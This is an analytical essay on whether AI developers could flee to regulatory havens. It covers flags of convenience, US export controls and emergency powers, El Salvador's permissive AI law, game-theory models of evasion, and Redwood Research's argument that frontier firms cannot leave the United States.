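# Regulatory havens for AI developers and the effect of pressure on host states

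## What a regulatory haven is and what an AI developer could move

A regulatory haven is a state that attracts firms by imposing weaker rules than the states where they would otherwise operate. Shipowners have used such states for a century, and owners of capital have used offshore financial centres similarly. Some writers expect AI developers to do the same once governments begin to restrain them. Whether developers could do so depends on which parts of an AI firm can cross a border, as does the effect of any threat or penalty aimed at host states.

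In November 1922 an American company, United American Lines, moved two large liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, from the American register to Panama's. The US Attorney General had ruled that Prohibition applied to American ships on the high seas, and customers had cancelled more than fifty passages on the *Resolute* alone. Under Panama's flag the company could sell liquor once a ship had passed the three-mile limit. Little else changed. According to *America's Merchant Marine* (1922), a report in the *Auckland Star*, the company's president promised that investment and management would stay "wholly American" and that the ships would return to the route between New York and Europe after their cruises. A ship registered in a state with which its owner has little real connection sails under a flag of convenience.

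Offshore finance does the same with money. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) describes a trust in Liechtenstein that owns a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a flat in Miami for an oligarch who looted a Russian mining company. The flat stays in Miami, but each layer of ownership makes it harder for any one tax authority or court to reach the oligarch.

Both are forms of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's affairs across borders so that the weaker of two sets of rules applies. A developer's home state is the country where it is based before any move and whose law it would be escaping. The host state is the country where an AI project takes place, whoever owns the project. Panama in 1922, by contrast, hosted only paperwork. An American firm that trains a model in Texas has the United States as both its home and host state. If the firm trains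 the model in a Gulf country instead, that country is the host state and the United States is still the home state.

A home state can stop a departure only if it has kept the power to do so. The US Shipping Board had not kept that power in 1922, because the two liners had come over from the Dutch flag under an agreement that let them leave again within three years, according to a trade-press account in GG Archives' *United American Lines (Harriman Line)*. By December 1939, Washington did have the power to stop a transfer. The Auckland Star's *Sale of Ships* (1939) reported that Washington had refused to let the United States Line put eight ships on Panama's register, and that the company was asking permission to sell them to a Norwegian firm.

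### Frontier training and export controls

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Training runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a model and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it at every step to improve its predictions. This takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that run them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch, a research group that works from satellite images and permits, expects about one in five of these estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The chips are as hard to replace as the power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data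 Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing capacity. Builders can take a site from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds, the record will grow eightfold in the twenty-one months a developer might spend building a replacement abroad.

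Export controls are rules requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States a 2018 statute gives this power to the president, who exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps the list of controlled items and decides on licences, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, sets out. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the controls cover everything inside the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is. They also cover many foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts (usually 10 or 25 per cent by value, depending on the destination), and some foreign goods made with American technology. Such rules are extraterritorial,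 meaning that they bind conduct outside the territory of the state that made them. Sending or taking an item out of the country in any manner counts as an export, even without a sale, so a firm that ships its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model.

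### The parts of a developer

Unlike a ship, which is one object on one register, an AI developer has at least six parts that can be in different countries, and each falls under a different body of law.

**Legal seat.** A company's state of registration determines which company law applies to it and part of its tax bill. Business groups have long registered different companies in different states. The group behind the two liners put a holding company in Delaware above a shipping company under New York law. A 1923 textbook, reproduced by GG Archives, treated this arrangement as typical of firms seeking the best features of each state's statutes. Changing the seat does not always change how a firm is treated, though. Guidance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, warns cloud companies about helping to train powerful models for customers outside a list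 of approved destinations. It applies if the customer *or its ultimate parent* is headquartered outside those destinations, so it still covers a subsidiary in an approved country if the parent is based elsewhere. The Commerce Department told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, but GAO found a year later that it remained legally in effect.

Investment, securities and sanctions laws come from the states where a developer's shareholders live and its banks operate, so a developer with a foreign seat and American investors still has to deal with American financial law.

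**Staff.** Employees answer to the law of the place where they work, but their nationality also matters. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, this rule does not apply to US permanent residents. An engineer who moves abroad and explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague there has also released it, and may need a licence.

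A data centre used for training is subject to the planning law, electricity rules and any limits on training of the state where it stands. That state can also cut its power. Chips of US origin remain subject to American controls as well. Developers can train in data centres they do not own. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. A developer could likewise move its training to another country by leasing a data centre there, without shipping any chips. The American chip rules did not originally prevent this, because they did not cover renting computing power over a network. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 rule was an attempt to restrict such rentals.

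**Model weights.** The weights are the file of learned numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. They are the easiest part to move and the hardest to bring back, because the file fits on a few drives and a copy can be sent abroad while the original stays at home. Sending the file out of the United States counts as a transmission like any other. The 2025 rule also applies American rules to the weights of the most advanced models when they come from a foreign data centre full of controlled chips, whatever their destination. Publishing the weights removes most of these restrictions, because published software falls outside the regulations. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its weights once it has released them.

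The **market** a developer serves determines which consumer, privacy and product-safety laws apply to it, wherever it keeps everything else. It can escape a state's laws of this kind only by giving up its customers there. OpenAI, based in California, temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions.

The six parts fall into two groups, those that move on paper and those that move physically. A paper move changes the developer's registration, headquarters or ownership but leaves people and equipment where they were. A physical move relocates staff, chips, data centres or model files. The 1922 transfer was a paper move, and it worked because Prohibition at sea depended on the ship's flag. A paper move does nothing against a rule that depends on where the chips are running. A developer can also move physically at a slower pace by keeping its existing sites and building each new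 one abroad. Because capacity is growing so fast, the old sites would soon be a small part of the total.

### What a developer might be fleeing

Developers could have several quite different reasons to leave, and the reason determines which parts would have to go.

| Restraint | What it usually attaches to | What the developer would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Safety licensing | Training in the territory, or sale there | Compute and staff; if the rule is on sale, it must give up the market |
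| A halt on training | Data centres in the territory | Compute |
| Copyright or privacy law | The place of copying; the people whose data it uses | Data work and compute, and sometimes the market |
| Another state's export controls | The origin of the chips; the user's nationality or headquarters | Seat and ownership, or its whole chip supply |
| Political coercion by the home government | Anything that government can reach | Nearly everything |

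Some of these restraints are not yet in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A licensing law would make such vetting compulsory, and a halt would go further. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Coordination is central to the haven problem because a halt in one country leaves every other country open.

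A developer might also leave because of political coercion. If its government is punishing it for a disagreement, leaving looks more like seeking refuge than like evading a safety test meant to protect other people. Shipping has a precedent for this too, which used the same legal device that United American Lines later used to sell drinks. *Danzig*, a history of early flags of convenience, describes how the oil company Esso put its German subsidiary's tankers under the flag of Danzig after the First World War to keep the Allies from taking them as reparations.

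The worry is plausible for AI firms. In October 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer agreed, when asked, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). But coercion and regulation can be hard to tell apart. An administration official blamed the June controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" over a security flaw (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), while the company objected that the government had not followed a transparent statutory process. A host state would presumably adopt whichever description suited it, and sheltering a persecuted firm is easier to defend than sheltering one that avoided an inspection.

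### Three views and where they part

Some writers expect AI havens to form. Nussbaum argues that if shipowners can get around the law even though their ships are enormous and easy to track, software owners should find it easier. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, expects that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country may move their work to another.

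Redwood Research, by contrast, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that a company trying to escape American leverage would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property out of the country together, and that the president could block the attempt under existing law.

A third view is that some developers may leave, but other states can close the havens by refusing market access, withholding chips or putting pressure on the host. Marwala's own remedy is along these lines. He would allow a model to be sold only if there were auditable records of how it was trained and tested.

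These views are not strictly incompatible, since a small firm renting a few thousand chips and a frontier developer are very different things to move. They do give conflicting answers on four matters of fact:

1. whether weaker rules are enough to draw firms away from the customers, staff and infrastructure they already have;
2. whether any country outside the present home states has the power supply, the chips and the political standing to host a frontier project;
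3. whether AI firms that move do so physically or only on paper, and whether their home states let them go;
4. whether pressure on a host state ends a project or only causes displacement, the movement of an activity to another place when one place suppresses it.

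## The view that AI havens will form

The argument for expecting AI havens began as a comparison with money laundering. Nussbaum, who teaches at the University at Albany and used to be an intelligence analyst for New York State, made the comparison in June 2023, when there was no consensus on what AI regulation would look like. He thinks AI and illicit finance both move almost instantly and involve assets that are hard to find or seize across borders. In both cases, he argues, investigators need help from several countries at once, and differences between national rules benefit whoever complies least.

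Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to swing a national election in a neighbouring country by producing misinformation with a text model that has no protections and selling the output to one of the parties. Its home state may forbid this, so the firm splits its operations across several countries. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model under licence from a firm in Ireland. The training data comes from a country with minimal privacy law, the leased data centre is in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Officials in Brazil would see a tenant renting servers, and officials in Ireland would see a software licence. Investigators would need the cooperation of four or five governments to uncover the whole scheme, and the election might well be over before they did. Nussbaum expects enough AI companies to behave like this to seriously undermine regulation, though not all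 of them.

Shipping suggests that owners will re-register wherever a rule depends on registration. Nussbaum's broader inference, that software should escape regulation more easily than ships because ships are so simple to track, doesn't quite follow. Shipowners never needed to hide their ships because, as the *Reliance* showed, they could escape a rule that depended on the flag by changing flags. But a state that regulates the data centres on its soil, or the products on its market, can do so wherever the developer is registered.

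Tshilidzi Marwala's March 2026 article for the United Nations University makes the case with ordinary developers rather than criminals, comparing them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. He traces the opportunity to a mismatch between layers of governance. International bodies such as the G20 agree on principles that they cannot enforce, national laws follow each country's politics, and industry standards change faster than either. If one country demands strict stress tests of advanced models and another does not, skipping the tests becomes a competitive advantage. Marwala names no developer that has moved for this reason. He also observes that large multinationals can pay lawyers to handle dozens of regimes while startups often cannot. This complicates the idea that small developers will move to escape regulation, since taking advantage of differences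 between regimes also costs money.

### Why a state would sell permissiveness

Nussbaum points out that small flag states benefit extensively from regulating shipowners lightly. An example with invented figures shows why hosting an AI developer could also attract a small state. Suppose a state of a few million people earns $200 million a year from a developer in fees, wages and taxes. The state's lack of safety rules causes an expected $10 billion a year of harm worldwide, through fraud, cyberattacks and the like. If its residents suffer 0.1 per cent of that harm, they lose $10 million and the state gains $190 million overall, while the rest of the world loses $9.99 billion. A larger country that suffered 5 per cent of the harm would lose $500 million, more than the $200 million it earned, and would do better to turn the developer away.

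In general, a state gains from hosting when *R* > *sH*, where *R* is the state's revenue, *H* is the worldwide harm and *s* is the state's share of that harm. With these figures, the state breaks even when its share is 2 per cent.

Harms that fall on the host state can outweigh its gains from hosting. In July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago, a nation of 1.5 million, signed agreements that clear the way for American companies to build data centres there. According to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs, and critics immediately raised concerns about the sites' electricity and water use. The size of the expected harm also matters. If it were $1 trillion, the small state's 0.1 per cent share would be $1 billion, five times its revenue. A government that took catastrophic risk seriously would then refuse the deal. Governments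 are most tempted to host when the harm is moderate and falls on foreigners, or when they don't believe it will happen.

El Salvador has written much of this bargain into law. The Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025) allows foreigners as well as citizens to develop and train AI in the country, and one of its stated aims is to make El Salvador a key actor in AI worldwide. Registered researchers are not liable for experiments that go wrong if they do not deploy the system commercially or interfere directly with users' rights.

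The law also limits liability for harm abroad, which El Salvador does not bear, though law firms summarise the exemption differently. *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) describes an exemption for misuse by third parties outside El Salvador. *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law* (García & Bodán) describes a broader one, for misuse by third parties *or* any use outside the country.

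In August 2025 ANIA, the agency that the law created, issued detailed rules, the *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025). Anyone who uses AI to make important decisions inside El Salvador, such as decisions about credit, medical treatment or hiring, must register. Providers of general-purpose models do not have to register just for providing them, and systems still in training do not have to be registered if nobody uses the results to make decisions about individuals. The agency may not demand a model's weights, source code or raw training data. A developer that trained a powerful model there would have some duties to document it and design it responsibly, but no official could inspect the model itself.

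The benefit to the state is less obvious. The International Trade Administration's *El Salvador ICT Innovation Law* describes a 2023 law that removes income tax, capital gains tax and customs duties on new technology investments for 15 years. That leaves wages, local spending and prestige as the main benefits. The institutions are also young. In August 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster found that the AI agency was operating but did not yet have a website.

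### The game between regulators and firms

The host's incentives explain why a haven would open, but the states whose rules it undercuts can respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. Within one country it runs as follows:

1. The government decides whether to regulate AI to protect its citizens.
2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade.
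3. If a company evades, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. The company may then withdraw from the market altogether.

Their account is verbal, but a simple inequality can express the company's choice at step 2. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *e* the cost of arranging the evasion, *p* the chance that the government enforces across borders, and *L* what the company would then lose in fines and sales. Evasion is cheaper than complying when *e* + *pL* < *c*. A haven lowers *e* but has much less effect on *p* and *L*, which depend on the state where the customers are.

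Suppose, again with invented figures, that compliance costs $50 million and a haven lowers the cost of evasion to $5 million. A company with $1 billion at stake in the regulated market is better off complying once the chance of enforcement passes 4.5 per cent. A company with only $20 million at stake is better off evading even if enforcement is certain, so the same haven can attract small operators without attracting large ones.

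Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible outcomes for a single country. The government may not regulate. If it does, companies may adapt their products, or they may leave the market, as Google and Meta left China rather than obey its censorship laws. Or some companies may comply while others evade the rules, because the government lacks the skill or the will to close the gaps. Havens matter most in this last case, because the evading companies' products stay on sale beside those of the companies that comply.

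When many countries play at once, the game has four possible worldwide outcomes. The last column shows what each would mean for a haven.

| Outcome | What happens | Consequence for havens |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | States regulate separately and accept some evasion | They survive |
| International harmonisation | States align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition | They lose their advantage over the states that join, unless they stay outside and keep access to those markets |
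| Unilateral imposition | Firms adopt one powerful market's rules everywhere, as Apple did with the charging port that the EU required | They offer little saving, because firms follow the strict rules anyway |
| Global fragmentation | Each state insists on its own regime, and firms build separate products or give up markets | They can host firms, but those firms reach fewer customers |

The three scholars expect something close to fragmentation, with states insisting on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data and cooperating only where they benefit. *AI regulation* (2025), the journal article behind the game, describes a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation, which may push countries with similar interests into clubs. This only partly supports the haven view. In a fragmented world, a developer would have plenty of weak rules to choose from, but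 many markets would be closed to it if it operated from a haven.

Even when states agree on a common law, developers may still have some room to choose a more lenient regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, member states run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes in which firms test new systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will pick whichever national sandbox looks least stringent.

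A large country could also be a haven. Lancieri and colleagues read President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew earlier safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. Any such invitation was unstable, since seventeen months later the same government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

### The free-market version

Other writers agree that firms will flee, and welcome the prospect. *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, published by Human Progress in July 2025, compares governments to hamburger chains, arguing that McDonald's serves its customers better because there is a Burger King across the street. On this account, a country that over-regulates AI will lose its developers as the United States lost its merchant ships to foreign flags, and fear of that loss keeps governments sensible. Human Progress favors competition between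 governments over the joint enforcement that Nussbaum wants.

The comparison with hamburgers works for rules whose benefits and harms both fall on people in the host state, such as slow permits or high taxes, but it fails when outsiders are harmed. Someone who eats a bad hamburger can go elsewhere next time, but someone defrauded with a haven's model was never the haven's customer and so has no business to withdraw.

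The "flags of convenience" that Human Progress recommends are Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador. Much of its praise is for low taxes and quick company formation, and it commends Estonia for data policies that comply with EU privacy law. Singapore is an odd fit for the label, since Fortune (2026) reports that the country sells itself on regulatory clarity and strong governance. A company can have good reasons to like Singapore without wanting to avoid a safety test. Fortune reports that Plaud, a San Francisco company that makes an AI notetaker, is spending about $7.8 million to expand there, and its chief executive talks about standing out to customers around the world.

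### Small operators, released weights and frontier training

ClothOff, an app that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, closely resembles Nussbaum's imagined firm. A teenager is suing its owner in federal court in New Jersey because classmates used the app on pictures of her. According to New Jersey 101.5, the owner is a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the two developers named in the suit apparently live in Minsk. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that ClothOff had disguised its sales as purchases of downloadable gaming content. The sellers' accounts led to companies in several countries, including the United States and New Zealand.

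San Francisco's city attorney has sued over 16 websites of the same kind. Heise online's *USA: Lawsuit against 16 deep nude websites* reported that most of the companies were in Estonia, one was in Serbia and others were in Britain and the United States, and that it was unclear who was behind several of them. Such suits are still unusual. Indicator notes that most lawsuits have been against the people who made and shared the images. In the game's terms, *p* is low and these operators have little to lose.

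These cases support Nussbaum's point about layers of companies better than they support the idea of a regulatory haven. Registering a company without asking much about its owners is different from writing weak AI rules, and some of the defendants were in California, subject to the laws they were accused of breaking. They relied on concealment, which may be enough for a small service.

The view is also stronger for small models and released weights. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects figures on how quickly AI capabilities become cheaper. Matching GPT-3, a leading OpenAI model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and about $450,000 two years later. In 2023 developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models, the large general-purpose kind, as open source, up from 44 per cent the year before. Weights also get out by accident, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked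 in March 2023 and outsiders built a family of derivative models on it.

One permissive state is enough to make a model available abroad, and that state has to shelter the developer only until the weights are published. After that, people in other countries can run the model on suitable hardware, and their countries' rules on training come too late because the model has already been trained.

Frontier training is a hard case for this view, as Nussbaum partly concedes. In 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and he relied on a forecast that such systems would become smaller and more widespread. The forecast has held up well for any fixed level of ability, but the frontier has kept moving, and the largest data centres have grown very quickly. A small haven with modest computing power can expect to have systems about as capable as those the leading firms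 had some time ago.

Control of computing equipment is a much bigger obstacle to AI havens than distance. Heather West of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told GZERO Media that training can happen almost anywhere, whereas data centres that answer users' requests need to be near those users. But Deloitte cites research from the Oxford Internet Institute which found that only 34 countries host any public AI compute and that 24 of those have enough for training. American and Chinese companies manage 90 per cent of all AI compute. Deloitte expects the share managed by others to double by 2030, but only to a fifth. A developer fleeing American or Chinese rules would probably end up renting compute from a company that answers to one of those governments.

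### The objection that flight is a lobbying argument

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, mainly disputes the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win a race between great powers. The threat that developers will leave is part of that claim. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* similarly predicts that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies European rules. In a co-written op-ed, Danny Tobey, who chairs the AI practice of the law firm DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon. Such warnings are easy to make but hard to check, because if legislators believe them, the rule never passes and nobody learns whether the firms would have left.

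Abiri replies that good regulation drives away far less business than its opponents suggest. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Abiri attributes Europe's lag in technology much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than to digital regulation. Abiri also points to the sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator, where authorisation took 40 per cent less time than usual and firms that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The investment figure may overstate the sandbox's effect, because firms that get through a regulator's tests were probably better prospects to begin with. Another study Abiri cites found a more plausible 15 per cent rise in funding. This evidence comes from financial firms in one country and does not show whether an AI developer would move abroad to avoid a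 safety rule. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be very expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Defenders of the haven view can fairly reply that a self-serving prediction may still be right, and that Abiri's evidence is mostly about typical firms. Typical firms may well prefer clear rules, but the firms most likely to leave are those that could not pass the test, and a few of them would be enough to sustain a haven. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, provides some evidence of avoidance. It lists "regulatory flight" among the reasons, meaning a decision not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. However, a firm that makes this decision does not necessarily set up in a laxer region instead.

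If capabilities spread within months, as Abiri's figures on falling costs suggest, a haven can acquire useful models sooner, but a home state also loses less of its lead when a developer leaves. People who expect developers to leave do not necessarily want weaker rules. Nussbaum and Marwala both call for governments to cooperate internationally, although Nussbaum warns that this may not work very well because similar efforts against money laundering have done poorly.

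## The view that frontier developers cannot leave their home states

A threat to leave matters only if the developer could carry it out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued on its blog in 2026 that American frontier companies probably could not. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape American leverage altogether, because it dislikes new safety rules or fears a government that punishes its critics. Such a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, since the American government could use anything left behind as leverage. If the company moved its headquarters to Paris but kept renting servers in Virginia, for example, the government could still enforce its restrictions through the American firm that owned the servers.

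The rest of the argument is about why the company would fail. The president could block the move under existing law, without asking Congress. The company could not move in secret. If it abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, it would lose its place at the frontier. Officials, legislators and the public would mostly want to stop it. The argument depends mostly on the claims about law and politics, because a company that the government was willing to let go would not need to hide or abandon its assets.

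### The power to stop chips and money

Chips are the easiest part of a developer's operations for the government to keep in the country, since a company that moves chips abroad is exporting them even if they are its own. Sending them through a friendly country would not help, because the definition of an export in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats goods in transit as exports to their final destination. Redwood Research adds that the president can change at will which items need a licence.

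The definition of an export is a weaker barrier to a change of ownership than to moving hardware abroad. Transferring registration, control or ownership to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the item is a spacecraft. An American developer could therefore sell itself to a foreign parent without exporting its chips, provided they stayed in Texas. But a separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign takeovers, and the chips would still be on American soil.

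The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers money and contracts. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* requires the president to first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president can then block transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, if the person or the property is subject to American jurisdiction. The president must consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately, then every six months, but does not need its approval.

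Suppose a developer agrees to pay $10 billion to lease a data centre in Norway. The Norwegian landlord has an interest in the deal, so a presidential order could forbid the payment. A developer that paid anyway would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 billion, twice the value of the transaction, and executives who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 20 years. Redwood Research concludes that the Act would stop even a company that left its chips behind, because almost any move involves dealings with foreign landlords, banks or suppliers.

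Under the Act, the president can block a company's property, but can confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only if it belongs to foreigners who were involved. Redwood Research points out that nationalising an AI company would probably need the consent of Congress, so a president could stop a developer from leaving well before being able to take it over.

### Model weights and staff

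One of the Act's exemptions may cover model weights. The president may not use the Act to restrict the export of "any information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, tapes, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. Weights are a file of numbers, so on a literal reading they are information. The wording's history supports this reading. The notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* show that the older exemption covered publications, films and "other informational materials", and that Congress added "any information" and the phrase about format and medium in 1994.

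However, nearly everything on the exemption's list is something that people read, watch or listen to, while weights are a working part of a machine. A court could decide that Congress meant to protect the exchange of ideas, and that a secret file worth billions of dollars falls outside that purpose. The exemption also excludes exports controlled under two older provisions. Congress repealed both in 2018, so government lawyers would have to argue that the exclusion carries over to the law that replaced them. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, but TikTok carried videos that people had made for each other. The exemption could plausibly cover weights, but the case is stronger for published weights than for secret ones.

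Winning this point would not help a departing company much, because the exemption limits only the emergency-powers Act and not the Commerce Department's export controls. The department can evidently extend those controls to a particular model by letter. It imposed its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models that way, and the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Some critics object that the controls do not generally restrict weights, but they did not restrict Anthropic's models either until that order.

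Employees are much harder to hold. The emergency-powers Act exempts transactions that are ordinarily part of travel, so the president could not use it to stop an engineer from buying a plane ticket. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but doubts that they could compete with their former employers using only what they remember. Mistral, a French developer whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, has recruited from American laboratories and bought American chips without much objection from the US government. Its record shows that former staff can build a serious company abroad, but it has not caught up with the American leaders, which is roughly what one would expect if Redwood is right.

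### Secrecy and starting again

A frontier company could not smuggle its operations out of its home state. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. The banks, shipping firms and cloud providers that helped would also have to know, and they would be breaking the law themselves. Nvidia has also built technology that can verify a chip's location.

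This is convincing for chips but much less so for weights, which a few people could copy. Redwood answers that a highly capable model appearing abroad without a large training run would look suspicious, and that the authorities could arrest the leaders responsible. Arrests might deter the executives of a large company, but they would not recover the copied weights.

A company that left with only its weights and its best people would still need computing power to run its model and train the next one. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have nearly all their AI data centres in the United States, according to Redwood Research, though it found no good estimates of where each frontier company's computing takes place. The US government could threaten chip manufacturers' access to American equipment and software to make them refuse new orders from the company. Any international bank that wanted to do business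 in the United States would have to turn the company away, which would make it hard even to pay salaries. Redwood makes one exception for a company already so far ahead of its rivals that it could withstand the loss.

How quickly the company fell behind would depend on how much it still needed to train. If it wanted only to sell access to its existing model, it could perhaps do so from a modest data centre for a year or two, until competitors matched it. That would be a problem for a government worried about misuse of that model, even though the company had fallen behind in developing new ones.

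### Leaving slowly

Redwood Research says a frontier company announcing that it was leaving the United States would be like the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The organization expects front-page coverage, fear that other companies would follow and heavy pressure on the president to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and Congress has passed limits on foreign chip sales with bipartisan support. Moving to an allied country might not help, since the United States has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China and has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran.

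That reaction depends on an announcement. A developer that moved gradually, perhaps through foreign subsidiaries, would never have to declare that it was leaving. Suppose it starts with all its computing power at home and adds capacity only abroad. The home share would halve each time its total capacity doubled, reaching an eighth after three doublings. The old chips would also become obsolete, so the home share of computing power useful for training would fall even faster.

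The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited such a drift. It left chip sales to 18 allies and partners unrestricted, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). To build more widely, companies could apply to become "universal validated end users", which let them put up data centres around the world under a single authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. American companies with this status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The developer in the example would have reached that limit after one doubling, and would then have had to add at least as much capacity at home as abroad.

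In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn interpreted the whole rule as an attempt to use the American lead in chips to keep AI development within a system that Washington could monitor. Redwood Research cites the half-share requirement as evidence of political will. But the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule and said it would rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). One administration adopted the requirement in its last week and the next abandoned it within four months, so it is weak evidence of a lasting commitment.

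The current US government promotes building abroad. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Commerce Department invited groups of companies led by American firms in March 2026 to propose exports of complete AI systems, including infrastructure and models. The government has also been willing to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Critics reasonably ask why a government that allows chip sales to its main rival would stop an American company from using the chips in the Gulf.

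Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, make other countries dependent on American technology, and can be stopped if AI becomes more important strategically. A departed company would bring few of these benefits and would be hard to get back. This is a good answer if the company breaks openly with the United States, but a weaker one if it moves abroad gradually. Each new data centre abroad would look like the exports that the government encourages, because Nvidia would profit and the host country would depend on American chips. Redwood expects a backlash even against gradual moves, but no current rule sets a limit on them.

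A developer that had gradually moved seven-eighths of its computing power abroad could largely avoid an American halt that applied only to data centres on American soil, but not an order that cut off its next delivery of chips. To keep control, a home state would therefore need rules that apply to the chips or the company as well as to its territory.

### Courts and hostile governments

A company could also go to court. Its best argument would be that the emergency-powers Act requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, whereas the company, its staff and its dispute with the government are all American. Redwood Research expects the president to overcome this objection, since presidents have interpreted the requirement broadly and could describe the threat as frontier AI leaving American control. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that changes in how presidents use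 the Act have led some members of Congress and policy analysts to question its oversight provisions.

A recent ruling went against President Trump's tariffs, which relied on the same Act. Redwood considers that case different because tariffs are taxes, while stopping a departure means prohibiting transactions. The Act supports this distinction, since it lists blocking and prohibiting among the president's powers and does not mention taxes. The ruling still shows that judges will not accept every use of the Act.

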